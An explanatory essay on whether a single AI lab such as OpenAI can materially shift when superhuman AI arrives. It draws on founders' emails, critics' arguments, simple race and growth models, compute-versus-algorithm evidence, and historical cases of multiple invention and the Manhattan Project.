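# Can One AI Lab Change When Superhuman AI Arrives, If Arrival Is Decades Away?

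## The question and the two arguments

Superhuman AI means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Whether a single lab could change when it arrives became a practical question in December 2015, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI, a nonprofit research lab with announced funding of $1 billion. Many of the people who worried about superhuman AI at the time thought it was decades away. Over that long a period, one lab might contribute too little to the total effort to change the date. But the field was small, so one lab might also affect it strongly, and those effects would have thirty years to accumulate.

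The dispute is about a counterfactual shift, the difference between the date superhuman AI arrives and the date it would have arrived without the lab. Nobody can observe the world without the lab, so people argue from models, from history and from how fast rivals catch up. They also assume a multi-decade horizon, meaning that superhuman AI is at least twenty years away when they make their argument. That assumption may well be wrong. OpenAI's leadership does not hold it today, since the company's retrospective on its first ten years describes OpenAI as "almost certain" to build superintelligence within ten more. But people made their cases about OpenAI with decades in mind, so those cases depend first on that assumption.

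### How OpenAI began

On 25 May 2015 Altman, then at the startup accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote. If AI was coming anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation." The exchange is public because the two men fell out and Musk (2024) quoted it in *Complaint*, part of his federal lawsuit against Altman. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contains a fuller text, in which Altman suggests a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guesses that many of the top fifty or so people would join.

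Altman's reasoning has a gap. Even if nobody can stop AI from arriving, a lab could still bring it forward by years, and Altman did not ask in the email whether his own project might do that. OpenAI's position has since moved somewhat. In a later essay, OpenAI promises to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", meaning it would hold back larger models on its own, and adds that the world needs broader interventions too.

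The founders announced the lab on 11 December 2015 in a statement reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). They wanted to advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a profit. They said they would strongly encourage their researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Backers including Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

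The announced $1 billion was partly for show. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the other founders had proposed raising $100 million, but Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not give. OpenAI says the money never came, "not even close." That is one side's account in a bitter lawsuit, though Musk's complaint mentions only tens of millions of dollars in seed capital. The gap between the announced sum and the real one is relevant to the question of dates because a headline figure can draw researchers and alarm competitors whether or not anybody pays it. Musk seems to have understood this. Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, describes a trial exhibit in which he tells Altman that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

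Nor did the founders themselves expect to wait for decades. In public they called the arrival of human-level AI hard to predict. In private they were bolder, as emails that OpenAI (2024) released make plain. In February 2016 Musk thought it likely that the chance of DeepMind, Google's AI lab, creating a "deep mind" would pass 10% within two or three years. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that enough computing power for a real chance at AGI might exist in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take two to four more. That points to somewhere between 2023 and 2025. (AGI is artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's definition asks for systems generally smarter than humans that outperform them at most economically valuable work, a lower bar than superhuman AI.)

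Sutskever also changed his mind about what was holding the field back. AI models become more capable through more compute (the computing power that labs use to train, run and experiment on them) and through algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same capability with less compute). In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, which come from top people, and that massive clusters of machines were less important. Seventeen months later he wrote that if computers are too slow, no amount of cleverness will result in AGI. If ideas set the pace, a lab that hires many of the fifty best researchers might matter enormously. If hardware sets the pace, cheaper chips help every lab at once, and a single lab changes the date mainly by spending sooner than others or by persuading them to spend more.

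### Two essays against the lab

Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander published an objection, *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex. He imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to be confident of its safety, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race, because skipping the tests saves time. The hope had always been that the smartest researchers would all be on Dr. Good's team, giving it an unfair advantage. Open publication removes that advantage, because once Dr. Good works out the principles and posts them, Dr. Amoral can use them to build and run an AI while Dr. Good holds off on building anything dangerous. Alexander writes that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research."

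Alexander's argument depends on a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from feeble to superhuman within months or less, and on alignment being difficult. Alignment means making sure that AI models "follow human intentions and adhere to human values" (Fortune, 2026). Alexander grants that OpenAI's plan makes sense if progress is slow and control is easy.

A takeoff could be forty years away and still be fast, lasting only a month, so the multi-decade horizon does not by itself answer Alexander. It does make publishing in 2016 somewhat less dangerous, because Dr. Amoral cannot switch on a machine that nobody will know how to build until the 2040s, and a lab can stop publishing in the meantime. OpenAI's founders had that in mind almost from the start. According to OpenAI, Sutskever proposed in January 2016 that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed.

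*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (Ben Hoffman, 2017) argues more broadly that OpenAI does harm whether or not its work bears on superintelligence. If it does, the lab's existence makes an arms race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind had a comfortable lead and could stop and check its work before doing something dangerous. A credible competitor removes that freedom, and published results help to create further competitors who may care less about safety. If the work has little to do with superintelligence, which Hoffman thought more probable, OpenAI draws money and attention away from people working on alignment by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safe superintelligence. Hoffman's example was Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a seat on the board. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four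 smaller AI safety organisations combined.

The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. Research can be partly relevant, in which case OpenAI could do a little of both harms. Or a famous lab could bring new people into AI, some of whom then take up alignment, so that the total pool grows along with OpenAI's share of it. Whether money and talent really moved away from safety work is an empirical question, and Hoffman's only evidence was one grant. Hoffman also opened with the condition that OpenAI makes humanity less safe *if there is anything we can do now* about the risks. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is far enough away can deny that there is.

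### The long-horizon reply

One commenter on Hoffman's post makes nearly that argument. The commenter argues that superhuman AI is far enough off that OpenAI affects it indirectly, by speeding up pure research and shaping the culture in which researchers work, rather than by soon releasing the decisive advance or setting off the final race. The commenter rates the effect on the timeline somewhere between modestly bad, because it leaves less time for other research, and slightly good, because more pure research might produce better AI designs. The commenter considers the effect on culture "a fairly big positive."

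The commenter's claim, which people sometimes overstate, is that a lab has only indirect power over long stretches of time. The commenter gives no figures. Another participant in the thread thought that Gym and Universe, free software that OpenAI had released for training AI programs, had probably made the world slightly worse by slightly accelerating progress. A third argued that removing OpenAI would not end the race, since secret American and Chinese projects might be the real contestants. Someone replied that fewer contestants would at least find it easier to agree on a truce.

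The culture of research can also speed up AI development. In early 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left for Tesla, warned Musk in an email, which Field quotes, about the lab's habit of open publication. He said that a lab that couldn't afford to compete with Google but still published its research might be "making things worse", because Google could easily copy any advance and use it at scale.

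By August 2020 OpenAI had shown with GPT-3, a very large language model, how much models improve with size, and people on an AI safety forum were asking what would have happened without OpenAI. One of them argued that others would have scaled up anyway, because models were already growing and hardware was getting cheaper. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) almost as a side project, and Microsoft had trained one with 17 billion, apparently to try out its own training software. On this view, companies would have reached the same scale gradually, over a series of papers, a few years later at most. An opponent thought this badly underrated conviction, since a company can afford an experiment without believing in it enough to run it. Plenty of companies could have paid to train large neural networks long before anyone did, and researchers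 only built AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom, once the computing power it needed cost about $1,000.

The same discussion produced a stranger defence of OpenAI, based on a compute overhang. An overhang is available computing power that nobody has yet used for training, so progress can jump once someone does. A lab that uses it up early brings the first steps forward and makes later ones smoother, perhaps without moving the final date by as much. A critic pointed out at the time that this works only if the returns to spending flatten out before AGI arrives. Alexander returned to the general idea in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He accepted that there are real arguments for a company to move fast now and become careful later, but he thought the ones OpenAI had put in writing were obviously wrong.

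### The arguments step by step

Two effects run through all of this. The share effect is the change in the arrival date that comes from a lab's own part of the field's total effort. The growth effect is the change that comes from a lab making the whole field's effort grow faster or slower. The case that one lab barely moves the date joins the long-horizon reply to the argument that others would have scaled up anyway:

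1. Superhuman AI is at least twenty years away. (Forecasts bear on this, but only time can settle it.)
2. Over so long a stretch, one lab supplies a small part of the field's total effort. (Testable, from records of spending, staff and compute.)
3. What one lab discovers, another would have discovered soon afterwards. (Testable in part, from how long rivals take to match a result. A rival who has seen that something works has already had help.)
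4. The rest of the field would have grown at much the same pace without the lab. (Testable in part, from investment and hiring before and after a lab makes its mark.)
5. So the counterfactual shift is small beside the time that remains.

The opposing case starts from Hoffman's claim about rivals and extends it to money and people:

1. A conspicuous new lab brings money, researchers and competitors into the field sooner than they would otherwise have come. (Testable in part, from the same investment and hiring records.)
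2. Early growth feeds later growth, because researchers train other researchers and investors chase results. (Testable in part, from the history of AI and of other technologies.)
3. The head start survives. The field does not run into some limit, such as the supply of chips or a missing idea, where a slower-growing version of itself would catch up. (Hard to test before superhuman AI arrives.)
4. So one lab can shift the date considerably, even if the date is decades away.

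The commenters who defended OpenAI mostly argued about its share of the work and how easily others could replace it. They said much less about whether the rest of the field would have grown as fast without OpenAI, which was the question Hoffman was raising. A longer timeline shrinks one lab's share of the total work, but it also gives the lab's effect on the field's growth more time to build up. Anyone who concludes that one lab hardly matters because superhuman AI is decades away is assuming that the lab has almost no effect on the field's growth.

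The claim about culture should be considered separately because it doesn't have to involve the arrival date. If a lab taught the whole field to test its models carefully, people could be better prepared for superhuman AI even if it arrived on the same date.

### How much of a change is material

People can agree on how much a lab changes the date and still disagree about whether the change is "material". In the 2020 discussion, both sides were talking about a few years. One participant pointed out that many people's forecasts had become so short that a few years was a large fraction of the time left, and enough to decide who built AGI first. The other agreed, but thought the difference between OpenAI building AGI in 2024 and someone else building it in 2026 was too small to do much for alignment research.

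The two arguments use different measures of a shift in the arrival date. As a fraction, a two-year shift is about 7% of a thirty-year wait and 40% of a five-year one. In absolute terms, it adds or removes two years in which people can work on alignment, pass laws or change their minds, however long the wait. The value of those years depends on when they fall, since a safety researcher can do more with an extra year when there is a nearly superhuman system to work with than with an extra year in 2016. A shift of weeks over thirty years is nearly always trivial, but it could matter right at the end if several labs were close together and one of them needed a month to finish a test.

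## Models of how much one lab adds

Two simple models lead to different answers about whether a lab matters less when superhuman AI is further away. In a race model, several labs each hope for a breakthrough that could come in any year. In a growth model, a whole field does more work every year until it has done enough to build superhuman AI. The numbers in both are illustrative, since nobody knows how many labs are in contention, how fast useful effort will grow or how much of it superhuman AI will take. Working through the models is still useful because it turns a vague disagreement about whether OpenAI mattered into a disagreement about one or two particular quantities.

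### A race between equal labs

Economists developed the race model to study how competition affects research. Loury (1979), in *Market structure and innovation*, imagined n identical firms that each pay for research that finishes at a random date. The first to finish wins. In the simplest version, each firm has the same constant chance, h, of succeeding in any given year, so the field has a yearly chance of nh and the average wait is 1/(nh) years.

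Suppose there are ten AI labs and each has a 1-in-300 chance per year of building superhuman AI. Together they have about a 1-in-30 chance per year, so the average wait is about 30 years. Without one of them, the chance falls to about 9 in 300 and the average wait rises to about 33.3 years. A delay of 3.3 years is a big effect for a lab that does a tenth of the work. The delay is larger when the expected wait is longer. If the ten labs had an average wait of ten years, losing one would add only about thirteen months.

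The 3.3 years is an average over two very different outcomes. In nine races out of ten, some other lab wins and the missing lab makes no difference. In the remaining race, the missing lab would have won, and without it the world waits another 33.3 years on average, because the other nine labs are no closer to success than when they started. The race model assumes that labs never get closer, so one that has worked for twenty years has the same chance of succeeding next year as one that has just opened. AI research doesn't work this way. Labs read one another's papers and hire one another's staff, and a lab on the verge of success usually has rivals not far behind.

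The race model also fits badly with the belief that superhuman AI is decades away. If the yearly chance is constant and the average wait is 30 years, there is about a 49% chance that somebody succeeds within the first 20 years. Someone who is confident that arrival is decades away thinks the yearly chance is close to zero now and will rise later, because the field still has a lot to build. The race model works better if success depends on one hard-to-find idea, which anybody might have at any time, than if it requires a long programme of work.

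Removing one firm also changes how much the others want to spend, because a firm's expected profit in Loury's model depends on its rivals' combined chance of success, (n − 1)h. This effect was closer to Loury's own interest. In some kinds of market, the other firms could make up the whole loss, as the title of Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of Market Innovation to the Number of Firms* (1987) suggests. If AI were such a market, removing OpenAI would not delay superhuman AI. But if Hoffman's worry about an arms race is right, DeepMind hurries because it has a competitor, and removing OpenAI would slow DeepMind.

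### A field that keeps growing

The growth model, which leaves out luck, assumes that a field's yearly effort grows at a steady rate g and that superhuman AI arrives when yearly effort reaches a threshold. Applying the threshold to all the effort so far would make almost no difference over thirty years, because in a field that grows quickly most of the total comes from the last few years. If g = 0.30, compounded continuously, effort rises by about 35% a year, doubles every 2.3 years, and after thirty years is about 8,000 times as large as at the start.

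Now take away a lab that supplies a share s of the effort, permanently, and let everyone else grow as before. The field has 1 − s times the effort it would have had, so it must grow by an extra factor of 1/(1 − s) to reach the threshold. That takes

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − s)) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g = 0.30, losing 5% of the field's effort delays arrival by about two months, and losing 20% delays it by about nine months. Losing half of the entire field costs 2.3 years, which is simply the time the field takes to double.

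Under this formula, losing a fifth of the field delays arrival by nine months whether the threshold is ten years away or fifty, because the length of the wait is not in the formula. This is the best mathematical case for the view that one lab barely moves the date, since nine months is about 2.5% of thirty years.

Some of a missing lab's effort would also move elsewhere in the field. Without OpenAI, many of its researchers would have worked at Google or at universities, and some of its money would have gone to other labs. If a fraction r of the lost effort moves this way, s in the formula becomes s(1 − r). For example, if a lab has 20% of the field's effort and half of that would have gone to its rivals anyway, s(1 − r) is 10%, and losing the lab delays superhuman AI by about four months.

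People apply the same reasoning to whole countries. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the amount of compute, so American labs could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than most people expect.

In the growth model, early work has almost no effect on when superhuman AI arrives. If the threshold applies to accumulated effort and is thirty years away, the first ten years supply about 0.25% of the total at g = 0.30. If nobody had done any of the work in those ten years, but later growth were unchanged, superhuman AI would arrive about three days later. By this arithmetic, nothing OpenAI did between 2015 and 2025 could do much to change an arrival date in 2045.

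The three-day figure is absurd because it assumes that later growth would have been the same. If nobody had done any AI research for ten years, there would have been no results to show investors and no trained researchers to hire, so the field would have had little reason to grow by 35% a year.

### When a lab changes the growth rate

If one lab's example raises the whole field's growth rate from g = 0.30 to 0.33, the wait for the same threshold falls from thirty years to 27.3. This gain of 2.7 years is more than three times the delay if a lab with a fifth of the field's effort disappeared. The gain grows with the original wait, so the same rise in growth would shorten a ten-year wait by eleven months and a fifty-year wait by four and a half years.

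But faster growth makes a large difference only if it lasts. If growth runs at 0.33 for five years and then drops back to 0.30, superhuman AI arrives only half a year sooner, a gain of about five weeks for each year of faster growth. After those five years the field is 16% larger than it would have been, and it stays 16% larger, much as if it had one more lab. If a limit such as the supply of chips later holds the field to the same size it would have reached anyway, even the half year can disappear.

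| Change | Shift if the wait is 10 years | Shift if the wait is 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal labs leaves the race | 13 months later | 3.3 years later |
| A growing field loses 5% of its effort for good | 2 months later | 2 months later |
| A growing field loses 20% of its effort for good | 9 months later | 9 months later |
| Growth rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and stays there | 11 months sooner | 2.7 years sooner |
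| Growth rises from 0.30 to 0.33 for five years | 6 months sooner | 6 months sooner |

In a growing field, OpenAI's share effect stays the same size however long the wait for superhuman AI, but any lasting effect it has on the field's growth gets larger as the wait gets longer.

For a lab with 5% of the effort, raising the field's growth rate from just 0.30 to 0.302 for thirty years would move the date by more than the lab's own share does. Nobody could detect a change that small in records of investment or hiring. Thirty years is a long time for the founding of one lab to keep affecting a field's growth, though, and other things come to matter more, such as wars, recessions, chip factories and whether the products make money. A burst of faster growth lasting five or ten years seems more plausible than a permanent rise, and at these rates it would move the date by six months to a year.

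### Duplicated effort

So far, twice as much effort has meant twice as much progress in both models. In practice, labs run many of the same experiments and have many of the same ideas. The economist Charles Jones allowed for this in a formula for how research adds to knowledge, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a version of it for AI labs:

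yearly improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

Here A is the quality of existing algorithms, and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ determines whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%.

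In the race model, a single lab matters less if labs duplicate each other's work. If their combined chance of success rises with the square root of the number of labs, going from ten labs to nine lengthens a 30-year wait to 31.6 years. If the chance rises in proportion to the number of labs, the wait becomes 33.3 years.

In the growth model, duplicated work doesn't change how long the loss of a lab delays superhuman AI. Losing the lab removes less progress, because other labs were doing some of the same work. But duplication also reduces how much progress the field gains from its later growth, so the field takes just as long to make up the loss. Losing a lab with 20% of the effort still causes a nine-month delay.

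With λ at 0.5, early work becomes more valuable because people in a small field get in one another's way less. If the threshold is still thirty years off, deleting the first ten years of research delays it by about three months rather than three days. That is still a small delay, but changing one exponent made it about thirty times longer, which is a reason not to put much weight on any exact figure for the effect of a lab's early work.

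### Openness and speed

Publishing is one way to reduce duplication, and OpenAI's founders had promised to publish a great deal. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists three possible effects of such promises: AI might arrive sooner, the race to build it might become closer, and more people might get involved.

In the growth model, if one lab's publications make everyone else 5% more productive permanently, superhuman AI arrives about two months sooner. The lab would have about the same effect by doing 5% of the field's work. A lab that publishes everything can therefore have a larger effect than expected from its budget, but only if other labs would not soon have found the same results.

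Bostrom thought that speed had advantages as well as drawbacks. If superhuman AI came sooner, people alive today would be more likely to live long enough to benefit from it. It might also arrive in time to prevent another kind of disaster, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. For someone who gives future generations the same weight as people now living, getting the benefits a few years earlier matters little compared with humanity's chance of surviving. Bostrom concluded that faster development looks good for people who already exist, but that its value is uncertain if future generations count equally.

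Much like Hoffman and Alexander, Bostrom worried that in a closer race the leader might be unable to pause and a careless competitor might go ahead anyway. Both problems can arise even if the arrival date barely moves. If a lab's publications bring superhuman AI forward by only two months but shrink the leader's advantage from a year to a month, the leader loses most of the time it could have used to stop and test its system.

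Bostrom also considered a project that starts out open and closes later, which is roughly what Sutskever had proposed to OpenAI's other founders. Closing could make the race less close, since competitors would no longer see the latest results. It does less to undo any speedup from the open period, because the earlier papers stay published and the people who entered the field because of them don't leave when the lab stops publishing.

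### If compute sets the pace

How far a lab can move the final date also depends on what the field is short of. Researchers might already know roughly what to do and be waiting for compute to become cheap enough. In that case, if the price of compute falls at a rate of 0.30 a year, a lab willing to spend ten times as much as its rivals can train a given model almost eight years before they could afford it. The lab might, for example, produce a GPT-3 or a GPT-4 years early.

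If compute is what limits AI progress, early spending by one lab could change when intermediate milestones are reached without changing when superhuman AI arrives. The arrival date depends on the price of compute at the time and the largest budget anyone will commit, not on what somebody spent on an intermediate model twenty years earlier.

In an insight-bound field, by contrast, researchers have enough compute but need a series of ideas, many of which depend on earlier ones. If a lab has one of those ideas two years before anybody else would have, the later steps can all happen up to two years sooner. OpenAI's decision to scale up language models might have been such a step, since it showed others what was possible.

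A weakness of the compute-bound case is that the price of compute does not fall by itself. Chipmakers build more factories and design better chips when they expect customers. A lab that shows large models are useful gives them a reason to do both, so compute becomes plentiful sooner. A lab can therefore change the end date through the growth effect, even in a compute-bound field.

### The compute overhang

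The overhang defence of OpenAI rests on the idea that early spending mostly moves milestones. AI had a great deal of unused potential before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and there were vast quantities of digital text to train on. If nobody had used these for AI until 2030, the first lab to do so could have made a much larger jump, with less warning.

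In early 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI had used the technique for ChatGPT, and critics said it had sped up the whole field by making AI more useful. Christiano replied that avoiding it would at best have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer. He argued that progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed their mistake.

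The argument is plausible. If a technique is easy to find and people will want it badly once they see what it does, holding it back for a year delays the final date by less than a year. But how much less depends on whether using up the overhang also makes the field grow. After ChatGPT, companies used the spare chips and did not return to the old trend. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, but ChatGPT very likely contributed to the rest. An overhang defence has to account for this effect, which could entirely cancel the overhang's reduction of the delay.

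### Which kind of field is AI?

Researchers can partly test whether AI is compute-bound by estimating how much of its progress comes from larger training runs and how much from better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

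To separate the two causes, the researchers estimated how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone, using three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size, so comparing them shows the effect of compute. The researchers attributed the remaining gains to algorithmic progress. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year. Better algorithms alone would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total increase.

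Depending on the Llama family, the yearly saving in compute could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, and algorithms explain between 0.1 and 0.5 of the 0.55 units. AI therefore looks mostly limited by compute at the low end of the range and hardly limited by it at the high end. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which may be false.

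Their central figures give a rough check on the growth model. A lab with the same algorithms but half as much compute for a training run would produce a model about 0.12 units less capable. The frontier advances 0.55 units a year, so halving the compute would set the lab back only about two and a half months.

More recent evidence points towards algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and outsiders had usually guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's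 largest models might well have used more than 10^26.

Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models shows what a new method can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. The difference came mainly from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise on problems and are rewarded for good answers. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored lower than o1, at 137. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures of AI progress and linked it to reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem before answering.

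All this makes AI progress look more limited by insight than many people assumed when they defended OpenAI in 2020. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because labs use most kinds of compute to find better methods as well as to apply them, by running experiments, generating training data and trying out ideas that mostly fail. A final training run can be fairly small even when the research behind it used an enormous amount of compute.

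The same distinction matters for a recent estimate of Anthropic's speed. The evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that this understates the contribution of the compute Anthropic uses for research. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute, and once Tadepalli allows for that, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to under half.

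Tadepalli's calculation uses a formula in which progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 46% faster, doubling compute alone makes it about 37% faster, and doubling both doubles it. If this is roughly right, a lab that hired many of the best researchers in 2015 would have had a real effect, but a shortage of compute would have limited that effect.

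The exponents are a modelling choice, though, and the data do not settle how well one input can stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they counted raw compute, researchers and compute turned out to be good substitutes, so a lab short of chips could make up for it with more or better people. When they counted how many experiments a lab could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the two were not substitutes at all. They had only 27 observations, and they had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. (The answer also matters for models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research, because a shortage of compute could stop the process from running away.)

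Ideas and compute are also hard to separate because some ideas help little until training runs are very large. Davidson (2026) gives an example with made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*: a new model design might save only 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A lab that discovers such a design early gains little from it until large training runs become affordable, and by then another lab may have discovered it too.

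## Past inventions and crash programmes

If one lab had never found a better method, how long would it have taken someone else to find it? The growth model assumes that the rest of the field can make up for lost work, but a missing idea may be harder to replace than missing hours. People began collecting evidence on this long before AI existed.

### How often somebody else gets there

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. They took the cases from histories of science and engineering and left out most of the doubtful ones. Going by the dates they printed, the second discoverer came within ten years of the first in roughly three-quarters of the cases with usable dates, and often in the same year, as when four men discovered sunspots in 1611. But some gaps were much longer.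 Gregor Mendel published basic results about heredity in 1865, and nobody else reached them until 1900, when three people did.

Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found more than 260 cases of multiple discovery by 1961 (Potter 2025, *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*). He thought multiple discovery was the normal case and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. But he was careful about calling discoveries inevitable. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton 1963) points out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others were trying. If funders cut the number of people working on a problem to one or two, its solution may stop being inevitable, at least for a while. Merton also thought other scientists would eventually make a genius's discoveries, but that it would take many of them. If he was right, a lab that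 hires many of the best researchers takes more away from the rest of the field than its headcount suggests.

The law professor Mark Lemley makes a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011). He goes through about fifteen famous inventions, from the steam engine to the laser, and concludes that several people developed nearly every one at roughly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within a few months of each other. But Lemley can be generous about what counts as the same time, since Walter Hunt's sewing machine came ten years before Elias Howe's. He also counts inventions that improved gradually on other people's work. The Wright brothers learned a lot from earlier gliders, but that doesn't tell us how long it would have taken someone else to build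 a powered aeroplane. Howells and Katznelson (2011), in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”*, accused him of getting the facts wrong on the Wrights, Edison, Watt and others, and Lemley defended himself in *Lemley Responds* (2011).

A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because its compilers went looking for them. Potter avoided this problem by taking about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and checking each one for rivals. He found another serious attempt, or at least a workable description, for 105 of them. For 72, somebody else had succeeded or come close. He found no second success or near-success for the other 118, or 62%. Some of those would surely have had one if the first inventor had failed, since people rarely keep trying to invent something that already exists.

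The figures are far lower for ordinary research. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists in which 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project. Assuming they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where labs deposit finished protein models in a shared database, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. If the chance that someone else publishes a given idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years is 54–67%.

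Important ideas attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular cluster drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one. Clancy suggests that an important idea might have a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, which leaves a 12% chance that nobody rediscovers it within twenty years. At that rate, the average wait is still about ten years, far longer than the gaps between the inventors in the famous pairs.

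Clancy concludes that ideas have plenty of backup when their importance is obvious in advance, but may have little when they look important only in hindsight. Potter is less worried about the second kind because his list includes inventions that looked minor at first, though he calls this weak evidence. Both kinds matter for OpenAI. In 2015 anyone in the field could see that human-level AI would be important, and DeepMind was already trying to build it. Far fewer people thought that training ever larger models to predict text was a good way to get there. OpenAI was therefore probably easier to replace as a lab that wanted to build AGI than as one willing to bet on that method.

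### Discoveries that came early

The photocopier is Lemley's best exception to his own rule. In the 1930s large companies were looking for ways to copy documents with light-sensitive chemicals. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney, searched the scientific literature and found experiments by the physicist Paul Selényi on recording images with static electricity. Carlson realised that static charge could hold powdered ink in the pattern of the original page. Selényi had not made that connection, and Lemley, who found no sign that anyone else was close to it, puts Carlson decades ahead.

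The world did not get the full benefit of those decades. Carlson made his first copy in 1938, but the first really successful office copier went on sale only in 1959. Mendel's head start brought even less benefit, because biologists took almost no notice of his results until others rediscovered them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, as Grace (2022) points out in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

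A lab can be years ahead and still have little effect on when superhuman AI arrives if nobody builds on its findings. This was a real possibility for an AI lab in 2016, but it became much less likely once the field had money and OpenAI's rivals were reading everything it published.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project is the usual example of a single programme that changed when a technology arrived. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within about two years physicists in several countries thought a bomb might be possible. The US Army took charge of the American effort in 1942. The project spent about $2 billion, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and tested a bomb on 16 July 1945.

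Germany started its own uranium research in 1939. By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and German physicists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. A rival with good scientists and an early start can therefore still be far behind the leader, which is easy to forget when reading lists of inventors who finished at about the same time.

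The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. Spies helped a lot. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet bomb was a close copy. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years. The Soviet Union tested a lighter, more powerful design of its own in 1951, which fits that estimate.

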